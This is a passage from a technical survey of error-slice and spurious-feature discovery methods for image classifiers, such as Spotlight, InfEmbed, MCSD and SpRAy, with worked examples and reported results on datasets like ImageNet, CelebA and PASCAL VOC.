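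In tests with planted error groups, Domino's mixture model did much better than GEORGE on rare and mislabelled groups of natural images, but for spurious correlations it did worse than sorting images by confusion-matrix cell. When the correlation is strong, a cell is already a good group. For example, most of the waterbirds that the classifier calls landbirds will be on land.

### Searching for one region with high loss

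Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches the classifier's penultimate layer for one region where the average loss is as high as possible. The region has a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$, which controls how quickly it fades with distance. An image with features $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

This weight is 1 at the centre and 0 beyond a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. With $\ell_i$ for the loss of image $i$, Spotlight solves

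$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the region would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. Suppose one mislabelled image among 1,000 has a loss of 9, 30 similar images elsewhere have an average loss of 2, and all the others have a loss of 0.1. With $S = 20$, a region around the mislabelled image must include enough neighbours to reach the minimum size, which lowers its average loss to about 0.5, so the method selects the 30 similar images instead.

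Spotlight starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and adjusts it over 5,000 small steps. A penalty replaces the minimum-size requirement and gradually lets the region shrink towards $S$. To find another region, Spotlight lowers each image's loss in proportion to its weight in the previous region, then searches again. Each search in the main experiments took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

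The user has to choose $S$. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest regions contained too few images to show a pattern, and the largest contained too much unrelated material. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for text and film ratings. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2% means a total weight of 1,000, so a group of 100 images that the classifier always gets wrong could make up at most a tenth of that weight.

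On FairFace, Spotlight's first five regions were much easier to describe than GEORGE's clusters: faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The dataset's annotations confirmed the differences in age and race, although Spotlight hadn't used them. On ImageNet, the regions contained people at work, tools, green plants that often hid an animal, food and people posing, and dogs. These regions combine many classes that the network confuses. GEORGE can't find such groups because it clusters each class separately. However, the loss doesn't show the direction of an error, so a Spotlight region can mix opposite errors that Domino would tend to separate.

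The results on about 6,000 chest X-rays were less convincing. One region contained X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and another contained X-rays with very high contrast, but d'Eon and colleagues could also easily spot both kinds among the images with the highest losses.

They also compared Spotlight with plain clustering. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the same features without using the losses, and chose the number of clusters so that a typical cluster would be about as large as a spotlight.

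| Dataset | Task | Mixture clusters | First spotlight against the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | perceived gender | 50 | higher loss than any cluster |
| ImageNet | 1,000 object classes | 50 | higher loss than any cluster |
| MovieLens | film ratings | 20 | higher loss than any cluster |
| Amazon | positive or negative review | 20 | two smaller clusters had a higher loss |

d'Eon and colleagues conclude that plain clustering tends to split a region of high loss across several clusters or pick out smaller failures. That fits the data, but the test favours Spotlight. Spotlight searched for high loss directly, while the mixture model never used the losses. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out a more basic problem with judging groups by their error rate: a random sample of misclassified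 images also has a high error rate and may have nothing in common. The case for Spotlight's coherence therefore rests on the example images.

Spotlight may also work poorly when spurious correlations are strong. d'Eon and colleagues expect that a network trained on Waterbirds would mostly represent the background, so a spotlight could do little to separate the kinds of bird. In that case, waterbirds on land would lie among the landbirds on land, which the network classifies well and which outnumber them by about 60 to one in the training set. The landbirds' low losses would hide the error group. Running the search within each class would avoid this, but it would miss groups that span classes.

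### Adding confidence to a two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot, the method by Plumb and colleagues, deals with the drowned-out loss by shrinking everything else. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute the classifier's penultimate-layer features and its confidence in the correct class.
2. Reduce the features to two dimensions with scvis, a technique developed to identify cell types in biology, and scale both dimensions to run from 0 to 1.
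3. Add the confidence, multiplied by a weight $w$, as a third dimension.
4. Fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters and choose among them.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

Confidence is now one dimension of three instead of one of 513. With $w = 1$, two images at the same place on the map are still almost a map's width apart if the classifier gives one a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.05. Because all the images have the same true class, the confidence determines the loss. But confidence stays between 0 and 1, so a few images with extreme losses can't stretch the scale.

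PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the *Bayesian information criterion*, which rewards a better fit but penalizes each parameter the model has to estimate. If each cluster can have any bell shape, an extra cluster in three dimensions adds ten parameters. In a class of 1,000 images, the extra cluster must then raise the log-likelihood by about 35 to be included. That is 0.7 per image for a group of 50 but 3.5 per image for a group of ten, so a small group needs to stand out much more clearly.

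This ranking puts the clusters from Section 3's example in a sensible order. The intact error group of 50 images scores $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, a ten-image fragment scores 3.6, and the accidental cluster of four scores 2.25.

Confidence in the correct class doesn't show which wrong label the classifier chose, so PlaneSpot can put two kinds of error in one cluster if they lie close together on the map. Adding the confidence also can't restore traits lost when scvis reduced the features to two dimensions.

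### Grouping errors by the training images behind them

The similarity between two misclassified images doesn't reliably show whether their errors have the same cause. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) propose that errors have the same cause if they depend on the same training images. They call their method InfEmbed.

It starts from *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on a test image $z$ would change if the network were retrained without a given training image $z'$:

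$$I(z',z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each of the network's weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, the influences of all training images on one test image would form a vector with over a million entries. Test images with similar vectors depend on the training data in similar ways.

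Clustering such long vectors is impractical, so InfEmbed compresses them:

1. Approximate $H^{-1}$ as $M\lambda^{-1}M^\top$, keeping 100 directions.
2. Calculate the vector $\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2}M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z)$ for each test image. The dot product of two such vectors equals the approximate influence between the images.
3. Cluster these 100-dimensional vectors with k-means.

Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two images' long lists of influences is at most a constant times the squared distance between their compressed vectors. Images whose compressed vectors are close together therefore have similar lists of influences.

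The errors enter through the gradient, and the last layer shows how. This layer turns the features $\phi$ into a score $s_c = w_c\cdot\phi$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

If $t$ is the correct class, the loss is $L = -\log p_t = -s_t + \log\sum_c e^{s_c}$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since $s_c$ changes with the weights $w_c$ at the rate $\phi$, the chain rule gives

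$$\nabla_{w_c} L = (p_c - y_c)\,\phi$$

The gradient is thus the prediction error multiplied by the embedding. For two images, summing over all weights gives

$$\nabla L\cdot\nabla L' = \left[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\right]\left[\phi\cdot\phi'\right]$$

Two images count as similar if the classifier errs on them in the same direction and represents them alike. Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier gives a waterbird a 90% probability of being a landbird. The prediction error, with waterbird first, is $(-0.9, 0.9)$. The first bracket then takes these values for different second images:

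| Second image | Prediction error | First bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, 90% landbird | $(-0.9,\ 0.9)$ | 1.62 |
| Waterbird, 5% landbird | $(-0.05,\ 0.05)$ | 0.09 |
| Landbird, 90% waterbird | $(0.9,\ -0.9)$ | −1.62 |

Another waterbird with the same error gives a large positive value, a correctly classified waterbird gives a value near zero, and a landbird with the opposite error gives a negative value. Wang and colleagues argue that this product follows from the definition of a shared cause, so InfEmbed doesn't need a weight like Domino's $\gamma$. Users still have to choose the number of clusters and which layers to include. They often include layers before the last, where the gradient has a more complicated form.

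InfEmbed can also look for the training images that most harm the model's predictions on a cluster, which Wang and colleagues call the cluster's *opponents*. It sums the vectors of the cluster's images and finds the training images whose vectors have the most negative dot product with this sum. Looking at these images may show where the errors come from, though a person still has to recognise the feature responsible.

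InfEmbed needs access to the network's gradients and training data, while Domino needs only labels, predictions and an outside embedding. But InfEmbed scored higher than Domino in eight of nine kinds of test with planted error groups.

### Splitting until a cluster meets a rule

A user who can't say how many clusters to ask for may well know what size of problem would matter. InfEmbed-Rule lets the user state a maximum accuracy $A$, a minimum size $S$ and a number of branches $B$. Starting with all the images, it checks each group:

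1. If the group has at least $S$ images and an accuracy of at most $A$, return it.
2. If it has fewer than $S$ images, drop it.
3. Otherwise, split it into $B$ clusters with k-means and check each of them in the same way.

The procedure returns a large error group whole as soon as the group meets the rule, which avoids the fragments that over-clustering produces. But that group may be too broad. For example, with $A = 40\%$, the procedure would return a group of 200 images with 40% accuracy without splitting it, even if the classifier always fails on 100 of them and is 80% accurate on the other 100.

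Wang and colleagues applied the rule to a pretrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which had about 70% accuracy. Using three branches, they looked for groups of at least 25 images with an accuracy of at most 40%, and found 25 groups with 954 images in total. In one group, the network often misclassified sidewinders as horned vipers. Another, less obvious group consisted mostly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. All the opponents they show for this group contain a clock hand, and they conclude that the network treats clock hands and snakes as similar. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the hands. For simplicity, they searched for opponents among the test images instead of the training images.

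They also tested the method on errors with a known cause, using X-rays that a network had to sort into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group and left the test images unchanged. For each signal, the worst group that InfEmbed-Rule returned consisted mostly of mid-puberty images, and around 80% of its opponents were training images with the signal. These errors were easy to find, because they affected a whole class and a table of accuracy by class might have revealed them. The opponents are more informative, since they point to the training images responsible. But every mid-puberty training image carried the signal, so the 80% can't show whether the method had picked up the signal or just the class.

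### Measuring accuracy when errors shaped the cluster

When a method uses the classifier's errors to form a cluster, the cluster's low accuracy is no longer good evidence of a problem. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would make it look as if the classifier always fails on such images.

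InfEmbed can produce clusters made up almost entirely of errors. Wang and colleagues tested it on a text classifier that sorted 7,600 news articles into four subjects with about 94% accuracy, making 475 errors. They asked for 25 clusters and examined those with at least ten articles and at most 10% accuracy. These nine clusters held 452 articles, with an overall accuracy of 3%, and contained 92% of all the errors. One held 45 business stories that the classifier had all labelled as world news. Wang and colleagues suggest that country names in the text may have misled it. But the cluster could look exactly the same if the classifier had correctly labelled another 405 business stories with country names.

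Section 4 recommended assigning new images to the nearest cluster and measuring accuracy again. That check fails if the assignment uses the new images' labels or predictions, because new errors will then join the error clusters even when they share no cause, so the assignment must depend on appearance alone. Spotlight already meets this requirement because it weights each image only by its position. With Domino, an auditor can fit the components as usual and then assign new images with $\gamma = 0$. With PlaneSpot or InfEmbed, the auditor can train a small classifier to recognise a cluster's members from ordinary embeddings and apply it to new images. If the audited model's accuracy is still low on the images this classifier selects, the cluster corresponds to something visible that is associated with errors.

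### Compactness on a neighbour graph

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) include this step in MCSD, their method in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They also replace distance from a centre with links between neighbours, because image embeddings tend to lie on curved, lower-dimensional surfaces, where straight-line distance can be misleading. In CelebA, for example, the embeddings of blond men had a higher variance (39.6) than those of blond people in general (36.2), although blond men are the more specific group. A low-variance criterion, such as the one k-means uses, would not favour separating them.

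MCSD links each image to its ten nearest neighbours and sets $q_{ij} = 1$ if image $j$ is one of the neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The *compactness* of a group $\hat S$ is the average number of these neighbours that are also in the group:

$$MC(\hat S) = \frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in \hat S} q_{ij}$$

The maximum compactness is 10. A random 5% of the images would have a compactness of about 0.5, since each neighbour has a 5% chance of being in the group. Larger groups have higher values by chance, so comparisons are only fair between groups of the same size.

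To find an error group, MCSD gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\ell_i + \lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\alpha$ is the share of them allowed in the group, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of compactness. It keeps the $\alpha n$ images with the highest weights. It then trains a small network on their embeddings to find the group among new images. To find another group, the user removes the first and runs the method again.

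Correctly classified images can join the group if they have enough neighbours in it. With $\lambda = 1$, an image with a loss of 0.05 that is a mutual neighbour of six members adds 12.05 to the objective, because each mutual link counts twice. A misclassified image with a loss of 5 and no neighbours in the group adds only 5. This makes MCSD less likely to return just a list of errors.

Yu and colleagues show the effect of $\lambda$ on the blond faces in CelebA, where the classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4%.

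| $\lambda$ | Accuracy in the group | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 4.85 |
| 2 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 3 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the method picks the images with the highest losses, yet accuracy on the new images was higher than with $\lambda = 0.8$, probably because scattered errors have no common appearance for the small network to learn. Some weight on compactness helps find more errors of the same kind, but too much includes images that the classifier gets right. Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for their case studies by splitting the validation images in two. They found groups in one half and kept the value that gave the most compact group in the other, provided the classifier's accuracy on that group was at least 15 points below average.

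They compared MCSD with Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on CelebA and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They didn't include InfEmbed. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy on the group, followed by the group's compactness.

| | CelebA, blond | CelebA, not blond | CheXpert, ill | CheXpert, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 26.3% / 5.71 | 65.9% / 3.35 | 19.5% / 2.10 | 64.9% / 4.70 |
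| Domino | 34.6% / 6.07 | 82.1% / 3.58 | 31.5% / 1.53 | 88.4% / 2.82 |
| PlaneSpot | 68.4% / 2.92 | 93.6% / 1.13 | 42.8% / 3.66 | 69.5% / 3.17 |
| MCSD | 33.8% / 8.09 | 75.7% / 5.54 | 31.5% / 4.70 | 63.3% / 4.87 |
| Whole class | 76.4% | 98.2% | 45.5% | 91.0% |

MCSD's groups were the most compact in every column, unsurprisingly, since the other methods don't try to maximise this measure. Spotlight's groups had the lowest accuracy in three of the four columns. The sampled images are better evidence that compactness is useful. All the images from MCSD's group of blond faces showed men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's. The faces with the highest losses had no obvious pattern.

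MCSD also came first by a measure it doesn't optimise. On 886 classifiers with planted error groups, its precision at 10 was 0.47 for spurious correlations, 0.61 for rare groups and 0.61 for groups with wrong labels. Domino came second with 0.36, 0.53 and 0.52. PlaneSpot came last each time, whereas Plumb and colleagues, who designed it, found it competitive with earlier methods and often better. The embedding may explain part of the difference, because Yu and colleagues ran the other methods on CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot and Spotlight were designed for the classifier's own features.

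Because MCSD needs only a loss for each image, it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to an object detector for street scenes. The groups it found for pedestrians and traffic lights both consisted of photographs taken at night. The detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8% in the group and 71.4% overall. MCSD is slower than the other methods but still practical. On 16,811 CelebA images it took 171 seconds, compared with 93 for Spotlight, 45 for PlaneSpot and 26 for Domino.

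Yu and colleagues also tested whether the groups helped them choose new training data. They retrained each classifier with extra images that matched the patterns they had seen, and compared this with adding the same number of random images. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 37.8% to 59.8% with matching images and to 42.4% with random ones. On CheXpert, it rose from 40.3% to 70.1% with matching images and to 50.0% with random ones. For the blond faces, they looked at the group, concluded that it showed men, and added every validation image annotated as a blond man. This part of the gain therefore depended on a person identifying the pattern correctly and on CelebA having annotations for it.

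## Clustering attributions and attribution-weighted features

Using errors in the clustering helps only where the model makes errors. A bird classifier that relies on the background will label nearly every waterbird on water correctly. If the test set has hardly any waterbirds on land, the methods in Section 5 will have almost no errors to use, but the classifier will still fail on new photographs of waterbirds on land.

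Images can also be grouped by what the model used to classify them. *Attribution* methods score how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to a prediction. *Attribution weighting* uses these scores to scale, select or replace the vectors before clustering, so that two images lie close together if the model classified them for similar reasons. Birds that the classifier recognises by their beaks should fall into a different cluster from birds it recognises by the lake behind them, even if it classifies all of them correctly.

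### Multiplying each feature by its class weight

The simplest weighting needs only the output layer. Written out feature by feature, the logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias $b_k$:

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Each product $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of one feature. The vector of these products, $\psi_k(x)$, has as many entries as the original embedding, and its entries add up to the logit minus the bias.

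Suppose a network has three features, which measure lighting, background and the object. Their weights for one class are 0.1, 2 and 1, and the bias is zero. The network predicts the class whenever the logit is positive. All four images below belong to the class.

| Image | Lighting, background, object | Weighted features | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
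| C | (10, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| D | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 4 |

In the raw features, A is 2.2 units from C but 10 units from B. Clustering therefore groups by lighting, which hardly affects the prediction, and pairs A with C and B with D. In the weighted features, A is 1 unit from B and 4.1 units from C, so clustering groups by background and pairs A with B and C with D.

The network classifies all four images correctly, so both clusters have 100% accuracy and a search for errors would find none. But the background supplies four of the five points in C's logit and all of D's. C and D also have the two most confident predictions, so sorting by confidence would put them last on a list of images to check.

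With several classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class changes the weighted features without changing any prediction. If every class's lighting weight rose by 5, A's first coordinate would go from 1 to 51, and the clusters would follow lighting again. Subtracting each feature's average weight over the classes removes this shared part. Weight decay tends to keep it small anyway, so the problem is probably minor in most trained networks.

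The other problem is that large contributions can cancel. If two features both measure brightness and have weights of 5 and −5, a change in brightness shifts the two weighted features by large, opposite amounts and leaves the logit the same. K-means would still count those shifts as distance between images.

### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a decomposition that deals with the cancelling. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the weighted features of each class in ImageNet. For direction $v_l$ and class average $\bar\psi_k$, the component's contribution to the logit is

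$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)\cdot v_l$$

The last part measures how far the image lies along the direction. The sum in the first bracket converts this into a contribution to the logit. In the brightness example, the direction has one positive and one equally large negative entry, so the sum is zero and the component contributes nothing. The contributions of all components add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

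Each image gets a score on every component and can score highly on several, so this isn't clustering in the strict sense. Allowing several high scores suits spurious features, because one photograph may contain two of them.

Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to alter the prediction. To see what a component responds to, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to raise the component's contribution. This produces a recognisable picture with a robust network, but would produce something like noise with an ordinary one. For each class, they made these pictures for the 128 components with the highest variance and kept the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

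A person then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest scores, and heatmaps for all six. If these images and heatmaps consistently pointed to something other than the class object, the person marked the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the results and removed disputed cases, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

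One component for hummingbirds responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. To test it, Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled some of them as hummingbirds. Some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and ImageNet has a class for bees.

This is much better evidence than a suspicious-looking group of images because it shows that the feeder can trigger the label without the bird. It also reveals an error group that may be missing from the test set.

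Because the contributions add up exactly, Neuhaus and colleagues could also remove a spurious component's positive contribution from the logit without retraining. They report that this reduces reliance on spurious features and hardly changes test accuracy. The count of 322 is based on one robust network and ten components per class, so it doesn't include every spurious feature that ImageNet classifiers have learned.

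### Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and LRP

Weighted features show which features mattered but, unlike heatmaps, not where in the image they responded. UDIS, the method in Section 4, displays heatmaps after clustering to help the viewer, but other methods cluster the heatmaps themselves.

In a convolutional network, a penultimate-layer feature is usually the average of a *feature map*, a small grid that records how strongly the feature responds at each position. ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid for images of the standard size. Grad-CAM gives each feature map $A^m$ a weight $\beta_m$, which is the average response of the logit to a small change at each of the map's $N$ positions. It then adds up the weighted maps:

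$$\beta_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial A^m_p}, \qquad H_p = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_m \beta_m A^m_p\Big)$$

Here $p$ is a position on the grid and $H_p$ is the heatmap's value there. The maximum removes positions that count against the class. Enlarging the small grid to the size of the image gives a coarse, blurry heatmap.

Grad-CAM is closely related to the weighted features when only averaging and one output layer follow the feature maps, as in ResNet-50. The gradient is then $w_{km}/N$ at every position, and both methods can be computed from a table with a row for each feature, a column for each position, and entries $w_{km}A^m_p/N$. Adding along the rows gives the weighted features, which don't show where the evidence is in the image. Adding down the columns gives the heatmap before negative values are removed, which doesn't show which features the evidence came from. Either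 set of totals adds up to the logit minus the bias.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) goes all the way back to the pixels. It treats the logit as an amount of *relevance* and distributes it backwards through the network. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ shares it among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, each of which is typically the input's activation times the connecting weight:

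$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a neuron with a relevance of 6 has two inputs that contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Under this basic rule, each layer passes on all the relevance it receives, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. A plain gradient instead measures how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4, the same two inputs would receive 30 and −24. Two common variants reduce the problem:

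- The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 1, which is larger than usual, the inputs receive 15 and −12, so only half of the relevance passes on.
- The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight. With γ = 1, the inputs receive 10 and −4, which still add up to 6.

An LRP heatmap therefore depends on the chosen rules as well as on the network. It can also change when the network is rewritten in an equivalent form. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes programs for computing and clustering LRP heatmaps. The software can merge batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, into the neighbouring layers before applying the rules. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged but may alter the heatmaps. Comparisons of clusters from two networks should therefore use the same rules and preparation for both.

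### SpRAy step by step

*Spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, clusters LRP heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed it because people can't look through thousands of heatmaps one at a time. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. SpRAy works on one class at a time:

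1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each image.
2. Shrink each heatmap to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for a class of 400.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting graph and look for a gap that indicates the number of clusters.
5. Cluster the images using the corresponding eigenvectors, for example with k-means.
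6. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster.

The grid size didn't matter much. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

Steps 4 and 5 are *spectral clustering*. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if images $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The graph's *Laplacian* is $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each image. If we assign a number $f_i$ to each image, then

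$$f^\top L f = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This is zero only if each pair of linked images has the same number. In a graph with three disconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there are three independent ways to reach zero and the Laplacian has three zero eigenvalues. If a few links connect the pieces, two of those eigenvalues rise slightly above zero.

For example, if six heatmaps form two separate triangles, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. The jump can be hard to see on real data. Lapuschkin and colleagues simulated four bell-shaped groups with centres 2 units apart. The jump was clear when the standard deviation was 0.4, but it disappeared at 0.8 because the groups overlapped so much.

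### Copyright tags on horses and padding around aeroplanes

The best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 object classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6% and 80.5%, so there was no reason to look more closely based on their scores.

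SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on a copyright tag near the bottom of the image. The tag came from an online picture archive and appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. Clustering the photographs themselves or the deep network's heatmaps revealed no such groups.

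Removing the tag from a horse photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow made it detect a horse. These tests confirm that the classifier used the tag. The researchers had already noticed the tag while looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse clusters show only that SpRAy can recover a known artefact.

The aeroplane case is better evidence, because manual inspection of the heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed the problem. The deep network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For an aeroplane in the sky, this creates plain blue strips at the top and bottom. One cluster contained heatmaps with much of their relevance on these strips. Replacing this padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and replacing it with sky blue lowered it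 the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips produced a higher aeroplane score than noise or mirrored image content. This is a single case. Section 9 describes a 2026 test of SpRAy on unknown spurious correlations.

Heatmaps can also correct a misleading comparison of groups. The deep network found horses more often in images with hurdles, so error rates alone would suggest that it used the hurdles. But its heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdles. Images with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose may explain the better performance.

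SpRAy depends on differences between images of the same class. In almost every boat image, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water and treated parts of the boat as evidence against a boat. When nearly all the images share a shortcut like this, most of them fall into one large cluster that doesn't look unusual, so someone who checks only the small, isolated clusters could miss the most widespread problem. Looking at the average heatmap for the class is an easy way to avoid this.

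### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to rank classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into clusters. They start from the coordinates that the eigenvectors give each image. For each clustering, they look for directions $v$ that maximise

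$$\frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top S_w\, v}$$

where $S_b$ measures the spread between the cluster centres and $S_w$ the spread within the clusters. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average separability over clusterings with different numbers of clusters. A high $\tau$ suggests that the network uses clearly different evidence for different images of the class, whether or not any of that evidence is spurious.

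They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they gave 20% of its images a distinctive colour and trained a network on the result. They then coloured every validation image to see whether the network had learned to rely on the colour. Six of the ten digits had a high $\tau$. In five of these cases, accuracy fell below 30% on the coloured images, compared with 98% to 99% on the uncoloured ones, so the network had clearly learned the colour. The method missed the eights, where $\tau$ was close to zero even though the network often classified coloured digits as eights.

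On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$ scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained an artefact. Within the other two sets, the ranking was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts. It therefore makes sense to inspect classes with a high $\tau$ without ruling out the rest. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as an artefact, so the result partly reflects their expectations.

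The clusters included a watermark on garbage trucks, mannequin heads above stoles, and Chinese characters across cartons. The laptop class had the highest score because of a cluster of computer-generated pictures, each showing the same laptop from the same angle with a different pattern on the lid.

They then added some of these artefacts to every validation image to see how much the predictions changed. The characters from the cartons and the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles lowered accuracy considerably. Further training with the artefact added to images of other classes made the network much less sensitive to both. But the garbage-truck watermark, which formed one of the most isolated clusters, hardly affected accuracy. A distinct cluster of heatmaps therefore shows that the attribution method assigned relevance to something unusual, but that feature may still have little influence on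 the predicted labels.

Another experiment shows why unweighted features can miss an artefact that accompanies correct predictions. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained a network and scored each aeroplane image by how far its features lay along the direction of greatest variation. The score picked out the patched images barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on images of other objects and labelled those as aeroplanes, the same score identified them perfectly.

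In the second case, the patch is the only evidence for the label, so it has a large effect on the features. In the first, it appears beside a real aeroplane, so the network can classify the image without it. The network was only 49% accurate, though, and may barely have learned the patch. The researchers didn't run SpRAy on these images, so the experiment shows a weakness of one feature-based method but doesn't show that heatmaps would do better.

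### Artefacts that move

Pixel heatmaps work best when an artefact always appears in the same place. For example, two heatmaps on SpRAy's 20 × 20 grid can each have a total relevance of 1, all of it on a copyright tag that fits into one cell. The distance between them is 0 if the tags are in the same cell and 1.41 if they are in different cells. A third heatmap, with the same total relevance spread evenly over 100 cells, is at a distance of about 1 from each of them. Two images with the same tag in different cells are therefore farther apart than either is from an unrelated image. A coarser grid helps only if it puts both tags into the same cell.

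The horse tag produced two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Resizing the heatmaps to a square probably put the tag in different cells for the two shapes, which may be why they formed separate clusters. The padding around the aeroplanes, by contrast, was always at the edge.

Weighted features should handle movement better because they sum the evidence over all positions. If a network responds equally strongly to a tag wherever it appears, the tag always contributes the same amount to the weighted features. Attributions for an intermediate layer are a compromise, since they describe what a feature responds to and may still record roughly where that is in the image.

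Anders and colleagues found that the best layer varied between classes. The laptop pictures and a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes separated most clearly in the pixel heatmaps. For swimming trunks, an intermediate layer worked best. The two most distinct clusters in that layer contained ordinary photographs of swimming trunks, and only the third showed the spurious feature, bare male torsos. They conclude that more complex artefacts separate better in deeper layers. But the torsos also varied more in position than the border did, so the experiment doesn't show whether complexity or variation in position made the difference.

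A heatmap also doesn't record what it highlights. Relevance in the lower left corner could fall on a tag, a patch of grass or a ruler beside a skin lesion. GEBI, a later method related to SpRAy, clusters images using both the image and its heatmap, so the groups can reflect what the image looks like as well as which regions the model relied on. But irrelevant differences between images then affect the clusters again, and how much depends on the weight given to each part, as with the weight on the errors in Section 5.

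### Turning heatmap clusters into groups for retraining

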